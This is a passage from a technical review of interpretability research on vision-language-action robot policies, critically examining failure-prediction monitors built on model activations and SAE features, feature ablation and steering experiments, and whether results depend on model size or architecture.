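In a comparison of the same monitor built on three networks' activations, the AUROC was 0.93 for π0.5, 0.88 for PaliGemma (the vision-language model from which π0.5's backbone was developed) and 0.61 for the video-rating model. All three monitors include the elapsed time as an input, so the 0.61 shows that elapsed time doesn't guarantee a high score. But PaliGemma was not trained on robot actions, and its high score suggests that much of the signal is visible in the camera images.

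On a real arm, the probe scored individual moments in 120 rollouts of six tasks. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78, although the six task scores in its table average 0.72. The AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, which is worse than guessing, but leaving that task out of the probe's training data raised it to 0.84. With 20 rollouts per task, the task scores are probably very noisy.

### A failing run or a hard task?

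In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured warning time more carefully. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite and kept 95 of these rollouts for testing. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 rollouts. Their monitor is a logistic regression on activations averaged over the most recent 40 steps, using either the raw activations or the 2,048 features of an SAE. Over all moments in the test rollouts, its AUROC was 0.80 with raw activations and 0.81 with SAE features.

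To find out when a failure became unavoidable, the researchers restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue four times from each. The point of no return is the earliest tested state for which every attempt failed, both from that state and from all later tested states. Four attempts per state give only a rough estimate, and attempts from late states can fail simply because time runs out. The table shows the results for SAE features at three alarm thresholds.

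| Threshold | False alarms | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.71 using SAE features and 0.65 using raw activations. But success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. A monitor that used only each task's success rate would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 rollouts, a calculation that is not in the paper. Rogers and colleagues compare their monitor's accuracy with always guessing the more common outcome at each time step, a baseline that doesn't account for differences between tasks. Comparing failures and successes within each task would show whether the monitor detects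 anything beyond task difficulty.

The monitor uses activations from image tokens at layer 0. In OpenVLA, these tokens can't receive information from the instruction, so the monitor works from lightly processed camera images. Its success therefore doesn't show that the policy represents its own coming failure.

### A failing run, a long episode or an odd scene?

Grant and colleagues also trained probes to predict success, with an AUROC of 0.97 for OpenVLA-OFT and an accuracy of 96.4% for GR00T N1.5, or 97.7% at the best action layer. They don't say when in a rollout they took the activations or how they separated training from test data. Always predicting success would be right for 83.9% of GR00T N1.5's baseline rollouts. In OpenVLA-OFT, probes could also decode the length of the rollout, which is a strong clue to the outcome because failed rollouts usually continue until the time limit.

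In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla summarised π0.5's activations and attention over each LIBERO episode to predict failure. The best predictor was the confidence of probes for movement direction. Attention to the image tokens was also predictive, while probes for the gripper's state were weaker. Yang and Mokalla compared these signals with the distance from an average successful episode and with probes trained on random labels. Meaningful direction labels improved prediction, so the result doesn't come from just any projection of the activations. However, features that summarise a whole episode can't provide a warning during it, and they may also reflect its length.

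Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) addressed length more directly in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Their monitor, MIND, uses only SAE features they could name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". It tracks whether each feature is active, how active it has been over three time windows and how often it switches on and off. A logistic or decision-tree model turns these numbers into a score.

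MIND was tested on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, another model with an action expert. For π0.5 in simulation, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.991 on a test set of 77 failures and 88 successes. It caught 99% of the failures with 3% false alarms. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, so the monitor typically detected failures soon after they started rather than predicting them.

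The researchers compared MIND with a rule that raises an alarm when a rollout outlasts 95% of successful ones. The rule took a median of 49 to 158 steps to raise an alarm after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND, so MIND responds to more than a long episode. The researchers don't report the rule's AUROC, though, which could also be high. In the LingBot-VLA tests, they gave MIND only the opening frames, so episode length couldn't help it predict failure, and its AUROC was 0.58 for lifting a pot and 0.72 for ringing a bell. These lower scores don't prove that MIND depends on length elsewhere, because 58 of the 91 failures with the pot happened after both arms had grasped it, later than the frames MIND received.

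How the training data defines failure also matters. Park, Li and colleagues, in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, argue that labelling every step of a failed rollout as a failure obscures the moments that reveal the problem. Rogers and colleagues label every step by the final outcome. Ahmed and colleagues leave out the steps before the failure begins, but they define its start partly by elapsed time. They count a rollout as failing once 90% of successful ones have reached a stage that it never reaches, or from its last drop of the object if that comes earlier.

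A monitor can also predict the outcome by detecting an unusual scene. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, blocking part of the view lowered OpenVLA's successes from 57 of 100 episodes to 17 of 100. A monitor that detected only the blocked view would separate failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of about 0.71 (again, not a figure from the paper). Ahmed and colleagues partly avoided this problem with π0.5 by moving the objects in every rollout, so detecting that something had moved would not help predict failure, although larger displacements may have caused more failures.

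### Monitors on unseen tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the most thorough test on new tasks. They trained each monitor on three of the six simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The table shows AUROC for whole rollouts.

| What the monitor uses | All tasks in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, trained on failures as well | 0.930 | 0.896 |
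| Uncertainty of the predicted actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Unfamiliar activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Unfamiliar camera images | 0.881 | 0.667 |

Monitors that flag anything unfamiliar did much worse on new tasks, as expected if they misclassify a new task as a failure. The progress probe lost almost no accuracy, but its ability to track elapsed time would also carry over to a new task. π0.5 had been fine-tuned on all of these tasks, so they were new only to the monitors.

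The other studies provide less evidence about new tasks. Ahmed and colleagues included one unseen task per suite in their OpenVLA tests but didn't report a separate AUROC for the unseen tasks. Their π0.5 tests used new layouts of familiar tasks. Rogers and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten tasks, and Mahato and Ren's test episodes even shared their starting states and seed with the training data.

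Failure signals may transfer across tasks. Miao and colleagues report in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* that failures on different tasks share much of their activation structure, while successes vary by task.

### What SAE features add and what they cost

Three studies compared SAE features with the raw activations they were computed from. Jin and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. The other scores are AUROCs.

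| Test | Raw activations | SAE features | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Long, all moments | 0.80 | 0.81 | Rogers and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 | 0.991 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | Ahmed and colleagues |
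| π0.5, real arm, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.976 | 0.794 | Jin and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.942 | 0.926 | Jin and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.896 | 0.837 | Jin and colleagues |

Using SAE features lowered accuracy only slightly in the first two studies but by up to 18 percentage points in the third. Jin and colleagues averaged the features over the complete rollout, which removes all information about timing. Ahmed and colleagues encoded each token separately and gave their monitor a memory, which may explain why their accuracy fell less. Only Jin and colleagues included a baseline that predicted failure from the task alone. It reached just 0.55 to 0.64, so their probes clearly detected more than task difficulty. However, like Yang and Mokalla, they tested whether failure could be recognized after it had happened.

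The real-arm results are close to guessing for both kinds of input. Operators stopped the arm about two seconds after a failure began, so the recordings contain little of each failure.

Features can help identify what went wrong, whereas a progress probe detects only that the robot is behind. MIND's logistic score is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each named feature contributed to an alarm. In one OpenVLA failure, the feature for closing the gripper was active, but no feature for a grasped bowl ever became active. A language model turns this record of features into a short note. The notes mostly matched the record, but they named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, compared with 16 for a simple rule applied to the same record.

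Single features can also be misleading. Rogers and colleagues looked at the 30 rollouts in which each feature was most active. For each of the four features most related to failure, 29 of the 30 rollouts failed. But for three of these features, all 30 rollouts came from the moka pot task, where 26 of 30 would be expected to fail anyway. The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its rollouts came from four tasks. It is highly active when the robot stays almost still near the object.

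### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

Feature 480 may become active because the robot is stuck, in which case suppressing it wouldn't free the robot. Rogers and colleagues looked for earlier clues by examining the moments when the activations of such features begin to rise, but they describe the features as markers of the outcome, not causes of it.

Ahmed and colleagues found a feature in π0.5's action expert that was active almost only when the arm was about to move in a particular direction. When they fixed it at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. Directions found by supervised probes also pointed against the change in activations that would produce the movement. In OpenVLA, by contrast, fixing a feature at a high value usually produced the movement the feature was named for. Suppressing a feature that predicts failure in π0.5 could therefore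 make the failure more likely.

Steering a model towards activations from successful runs tests more directly whether the differences in activations between successful and failed runs affect the outcome. Miao and colleagues report that COAST, which steers this way, raised average success by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. Some of those differences must therefore affect the outcome, though not necessarily the ones a monitor detects.

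Researchers could run a more specific test using the simulator states that Rogers and colleagues saved. Starting from a state before the point of no return, they could continue the rollout many times each with feature 480 suppressed, with a random edit of the same size, and with no edit. If only suppression raised the success rate, the feature would be part of the cause of the failures.

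## What the comparison of models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters shows

Grant and colleagues compared six models, the largest of which has almost 90 times as many parameters as the smallest. The study includes only one or two models of each size, and they differ in much more than their number of parameters, so it is hard to tell whether results change steadily with size. If they did, researchers could predict how a larger model would respond to the same experiments.

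### What changes along with size

| What differs | How it differs | How it could look like an effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | SmolVLA, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 have a separate action-generating part; X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT don't | an edit may disturb only the movement in one model and everything in another |
| Action output | regression, flow matching or a variational decoder, with 8 to 100 actions per chunk | an edit may affect more actions before new images arrive |
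| Training | different robot data; GR00T N1.5 has a frozen vision-language model, while fine-tuning changed OpenVLA-OFT's through small added matrices | fine-tuning could change some models more than others |
| Benchmark | ACT ran only on ALOHA, the others on LIBERO; only SmolVLA ran on MetaWorld | easier tasks make a model look more robust |
| Quality of the trained policy | average success on LIBERO from 67.3% (SmolVLA) to 95.4% (OpenVLA-OFT) | a weak policy has fewer successes to lose |
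| Place of the edit | only the MLP output in SmolVLA, the full layer output in the other LIBERO models | the smallest model on LIBERO receives the mildest edits |

ACT adds little to the comparison because it takes no instruction and the researchers trained no SAEs on it. Masking the part of the scene where most of the work happens lowered its success from 100% to 10% on the cube task and from 78% to 20% on insertion. This shows that ACT needs to see its workspace, but not how model size affects the results. For most purposes, the comparison therefore starts with SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters.

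Policies with the same architecture can vary widely in quality. The public version of GR00T N1.5 that the researchers used for the Spatial suite succeeded in 69.2% of rollouts. NVIDIA, the model's developer, reports 97.65% for a version trained with batches five times as large. For the Goal and Long suites, the versions the researchers did not choose succeeded at most 10% of the time.

### Models of equal size

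π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 both have 3 billion parameters, but they are close to opposite ends of the range on two of the study's main measures. Override rates in the five language-taking models run from 52.1% to 99.8%, with GR00T N1.5 at 57.0% and π0.5 at 99.6%. With mean-pooled SAEs, π0.5 had the lowest average success of the five (3.3%) and GR00T N1.5 the highest (82.6%). The number of parameters can't explain these gaps, though some of them may come from how the researchers applied the measures.

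OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are a closer match, since they have the same 7-billion-parameter language model. OpenVLA failed with SAE reconstructions at every layer except the last, despite an $R^2$ of 0.87 to 0.96, while OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success. Grant and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models represent actions, though the number of passes per chunk could also contribute. Model size can't be the cause.

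When both models received identical images, the cosine similarity between their average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and 0.917 to 0.938 at the last layer. Averages can hide important differences, so this similarity does not by itself show that the two networks work almost identically until late in the process. For example, if one model's average is (100, 1) and the other's is (100, −1), the cosine is 0.9998 even though the second numbers have opposite signs. Subtracting a common average and then comparing the models image by image would be a stricter test.

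### Removing one feature at a time

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues removed single SAE features that they had matched to concepts, then measured the change in success. They did this for about 15,000 combinations of concept and task. The table shows how often the removal had no effect.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Normal success on LIBERO | Removals with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
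| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 480 in the expert | 67.3% | 28% |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 1,024 | 95.2% | 82% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 1,024 in the expert | 89.9% | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | varies by part | 83.9% | 59% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 4,096 | 95.4% | 92% |

The smallest of these models has the lowest rate and the largest has the highest, so larger models might seem more robust. A simple way to check is to fit the line

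$$y = a + b\,\log_2 N$$

where $y$ is the percentage of removals with no effect, $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the change in $y$ for each doubling of size. For these five models, $b$ is about 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −13 to 33. Without SmolVLA, where the researchers edited only the MLP output, $b$ falls to 1.6. (These calculations are not in the paper.) The apparent trend therefore depends on a single model with a different intervention.

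The researchers conclude that width, the number of values in each activation vector, doesn't predict sensitivity. π0.5 and X-VLA support this because they have the same width but differ greatly in sensitivity. This shows that width isn't the only influence, but five models are too few to rule out any effect of width.

With per-token SAEs, reconstruction error rises with model size across all five models, from SmolVLA through X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5 to OpenVLA-OFT. This may be because the SAEs keep 64 active features whatever the model's width. With eight features per dimension, 64 is 1.7% of the features for SmolVLA's expert but only 0.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. Reconstructing 4,096 numbers from 64 features is also harder than reconstructing 480. An unrelated measure would rise or fall in exact order of size one time in 60, so one such match is unsurprising in a study with many measures.

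The no-effect rate follows the policies' normal success more closely than their size. Ranking the models by no-effect rate gives the same order as ranking them by normal success, except that π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 swap places. Random variation could explain part of this, because it would make a weaker policy look more sensitive even if it weren't. If researchers compare five rollouts with a feature and five without it, and the feature has no influence, a policy that succeeds 98% of the time will have the same number of successes in both batches in 83% of comparisons. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the batches will match in only 25% of comparisons.

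The results for the separate suites depend heavily on the measure used. Each cell gives the share of removals that had no effect, then the average change in success rate in percentage points.

| Suite | SmolVLA, expert | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 14.6%, −4.7 | 82.6%, −2.2 | 68.8%, −5.8 |
| Object | 0.0%, −3.9 | 98.2%, −1.3 | 69.6%, −9.9 |
| Spatial | 32.7%, −17.7 | 85.2%, −2.6 | – |
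| Long | 20.3%, +0.8 | 74.7%, −2.4 | 42.2%, −5.3 |

On the Goal suite, SmolVLA looks far more fragile than GR00T N1.5 by the no-effect rate, but slightly more robust by the average change. On the Object suite, every removal in SmolVLA counted as having an effect, but the average change was 3.9 points. This could happen if the researchers compared small batches with a baseline from many more rollouts, since ten rollouts, for example, can never match a baseline of 87.6% exactly. SmolVLA's overall rate of 28% comes from only 140 combinations, whereas the suite results use 1,696.

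Removing features from SmolVLA's backbone lowered success by 10.7 points on Goal and 8.5 on Spatial, but raised it by 6.4 on Object and 5.9 on Long. Grant and colleagues say this is consistent with the backbone encoding the goal. But the test covered only 210 combinations, and the increases are more than half as large as the drop on Goal, so noise could explain much of the pattern.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of model. On π0.5's Object suite, removing features matched to concepts left success at 93%, while removing features that correlated with the actions lowered it by 14 points. For GR00T N1.5, a smaller experiment with 160 conditions produced much larger drops than in the table. Removing features throughout the rollout lowered success by 46 points on Long and 27 on Goal, but only 6 on Object, which had the biggest average drop in the larger experiment.

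The smaller experiment also varied when features were removed. Removing them only in the early part of the rollout lowered performance by 29.7 points on average, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5), while removing them only in the middle or late part lowered it by about 14. The researchers infer that GR00T N1.5 is most sensitive when it starts a movement. An early error also has more time to disrupt the rest of the task, so other policies might show the same pattern.

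### Where edits destroy success

To compare layers, Grant and colleagues counted the removals that lowered success by at least 50 percentage points. They also scaled features up or down and measured the change in success, but they report no scaling result for X-VLA.

| Model and part | Removals that cost at least 50 points | Scaling factor | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, expert | 40% or more at most layers | −3 | −84 points |
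| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 40% or more at most layers | 9 | −68 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | under 10% at almost every layer | −3 | −6 points |
| SmolVLA, expert | under 10% at almost every layer | 5 | −3 points |
| X-VLA | under 10% at almost every layer | – | – |

The models at both ends of the size range look robust, and the two in the middle look fragile. SmolVLA's result is hard to interpret, though, because it averages only 41.2% on the Long suite, and a task with a normal success rate below 50% can't lose 50 percentage points. The edits to its MLP output were also milder.

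Among the other four, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 have a separate part that generates actions, while X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT don't. Perhaps a separate part makes a policy more fragile because the edit acts directly on the layers that compute the movement. Flow matching alone can't be the reason, since X-VLA uses it too. But with only two models in each group, many other differences could explain the split.

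Scaling a feature by −3 or 5 changes it by four times its original strength, in opposite directions, while scaling it by 9 changes it by eight times. The fairest comparison is therefore between π0.5's drop of 84 points and OpenVLA-OFT's drop of 6. GR00T N1.5's drop is larger than SmolVLA's partly because its edit was twice as strong.

Grant and colleagues suggest three reasons for the sensitivity: manipulation requires great precision, errors accumulate over the 50 tokens of a chunk, and policies trained by imitation don't correct their mistakes. These reasons don't explain the differences between models, because SmolVLA also produces chunks of 50 actions and learned by imitation, yet its success hardly changed. π0.5 was most sensitive while transporting the object, so a fair comparison would also have to edit the models at the same stage of the task.

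### Why one tool can measure different things

The methods in this research mostly come from language models, whose design makes results easier to interpret. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, describes seven such conveniences as cautions for researchers who study VLAs. It divides VLAs into seven types and argues that between two and six of the conveniences disappear, depending on the design. The methods still return plausible numbers, but these no longer mean the same thing. The experiments on VLAs provide an example for each of five conveniences that the paper names:

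- **One residual stream.** Overwriting a layer of π0.5's expert leaves the backbone's activations for the current images unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT has only one stream, so overwriting a whole layer there changes the information about images, words and actions together.
- **One unembedding matrix.** This matrix converts a language model's final activations into scores for words, and researchers also use it to interpret neurons. In π0.5's backbone, Grant and colleagues associate 25.8% of the neurons in the first layer with motion verbs, and 40.3% in the last. They see this as a shift from what the model sees to what it should do. But the output of the backbone's last layer never reaches the expert, so those neurons can't influence the robot.
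- **Similar layers.** GR00T N1.7 takes in information from the backbone only at certain action layers. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the instruction's effect rises and falls in step with these layers. A peak may therefore show where the words enter and not where the network does most of its work.
- **One pass per output.** π0.5 needs ten passes through the expert to produce a chunk, GR00T N1.5 needs four and OpenVLA-OFT needs one. Suppose an edit raises the predicted velocity by 0.3 and later passes don't correct it. Editing a single pass then raises π0.5's action by 0.03 and GR00T N1.5's by 0.075. In OpenVLA-OFT, an edit that raises the output by 0.3 has its full effect at once.
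- **A target that can be checked.** "Paris" is either the right next word or not, but many different movements can complete the same task. Researchers have to choose a measure, such as the angle between actions or the shape of the path, and these can disagree.

Attribution patching closely matched exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so a method that works on one VLA can fail on another. Wulff and Cangelosi treat architecture as only a possible explanation for the different patterns they found, because the models also differ in other ways.

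They also used centred kernel alignment to compare the activations before and after each change of wording. This measure is high when examples that had similar activations before the change still have similar activations after it. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction word had one of the largest estimated effects on the predicted movement but relatively little effect on which examples had similar activations. Comparing only the similarity of activations would therefore have missed the importance of direction words.

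### Comparing VLAs with world-action models

*Beyond Task Success*, from June 2026, uses the same measures to compare three VLAs with four world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. LingBot-VA predicts future images and then actions, while Cosmos Policy predicts both together. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA predict scene changes only during training.

The researchers measured how smoothly the robots moved and how much they disturbed objects that weren't part of the task. They also measured the jump between the last action of one chunk and the first action of the next. Because chunk lengths differ, they report this jump both as measured and divided by $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk. Dividing by $\sqrt{H}$ would make sense if small errors accumulated like the steps of a random walk.

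| Policy | Success on LIBERO | Jump between chunks | Jump divided by $\sqrt{H}$ | Movement of wrong objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0% | 0.387 | 0.097 | 0.011 |
| LingBot-VA (Long suite only) | 98.0% | 0.153 | 0.038 | 0.157 |
| FastWAM | 95.3% | 0.298 | 0.053 | 0.212 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.156 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| π0 | 66.9% | 0.666 | 0.094 | 0.225 |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 0.298 | 0.094 | 0.211 |
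| X-VLA | 95.8% | 0.161 | 0.029 | 0.220 |

The measures show differences between models that success rates don't. Cosmos Policy and π0.5 succeed about equally often, but π0.5 moves the wrong objects much more. The researchers conclude that world-action models generally disturb other objects less. Cosmos Policy and VLA-JEPA clearly disturb them less, but FastWAM disturbs them about as much as π0.5 does. LingBot-VA's result covers only the Long suite, so its averages aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

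It is hard to find a measure that works across designs. π0's raw jump, the sudden change in the command, is more than twice as large as π0.5's, but the two are equal after the division that corrects for chunk length. The corrected value describes how large the change is for a chunk of that length.

The researchers also trained separate SAEs on each model and looked for features that represent the future. One of their scores for a feature with direction $v$ is

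$$\text{FCS} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\ \max_{1\le\delta\le H_f}\cos(v,\,y_{t+\delta})$$

where $A$ is the set of moments when the feature is active, $y_{t+\delta}$ is the activation $\delta$ steps later and $H_f$ is the furthest step considered. By this and related measures, LingBot-VA had the clearest predictive structure. But a feature can score well without predicting anything if the activations change slowly. If the activation is (3, 4) now and stays the same for ten steps, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) gets a perfect score just by describing the present. Comparing the score with the feature's similarity to the current activation would help to separate these cases.

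Separate SAEs also give each model its own set of features, so the researchers can compare the proportions of feature types but can't match individual features across models. Grant and colleagues point to methods that train one shared set of features on several models, but they have not yet applied these methods to VLAs.

### How to test the effect of size

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) shows why a test of size has to hold the architecture constant. It compares circuits, groups of components that carry out a particular computation, in six language models. The type of attention predicted how these circuits were arranged more reliably than the number of parameters did. In models where several attention heads share part of their computation, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and the researchers could disable them cleanly. In models of comparable size with standard attention,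 the circuits were more spread out and harder to disable. The study doesn't establish whether VLAs follow the same pattern, but if they do, a difference in attention type could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

A proper test would require training one VLA architecture at several sizes, for example 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, with the same type of attention, link between backbone and expert, training data and action output. Grant and colleagues provide a useful example in their test of how the amount of data affects override rates. They changed the number of demonstrations and kept the architecture, training steps and injected layers the same.

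Researchers would also have to train each size several times with different random seeds, because even thousands of rollouts from one trained policy can't show how much another training run of the same size would differ. The larger versions would probably succeed more often, so the comparison should use tasks that every version completes reliably, or versions saved during training when their success rates were equal.

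The interventions should all edit the full residual stream at the same relative depth, and the edits should be the same size relative to the activation. Random edits of equal size would show how well each version tolerates damage in general. For SAEs, researchers could adjust the number of active features until the reconstructions are equally accurate, since keeping it at 64 makes reconstruction harder for wider models.

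Researchers could then fit the slope $b$ from the earlier formula to the results and use the variation between training runs to estimate its uncertainty. Repeating the experiment with a second architecture would show whether the slope is a general effect of size or depends on the design.
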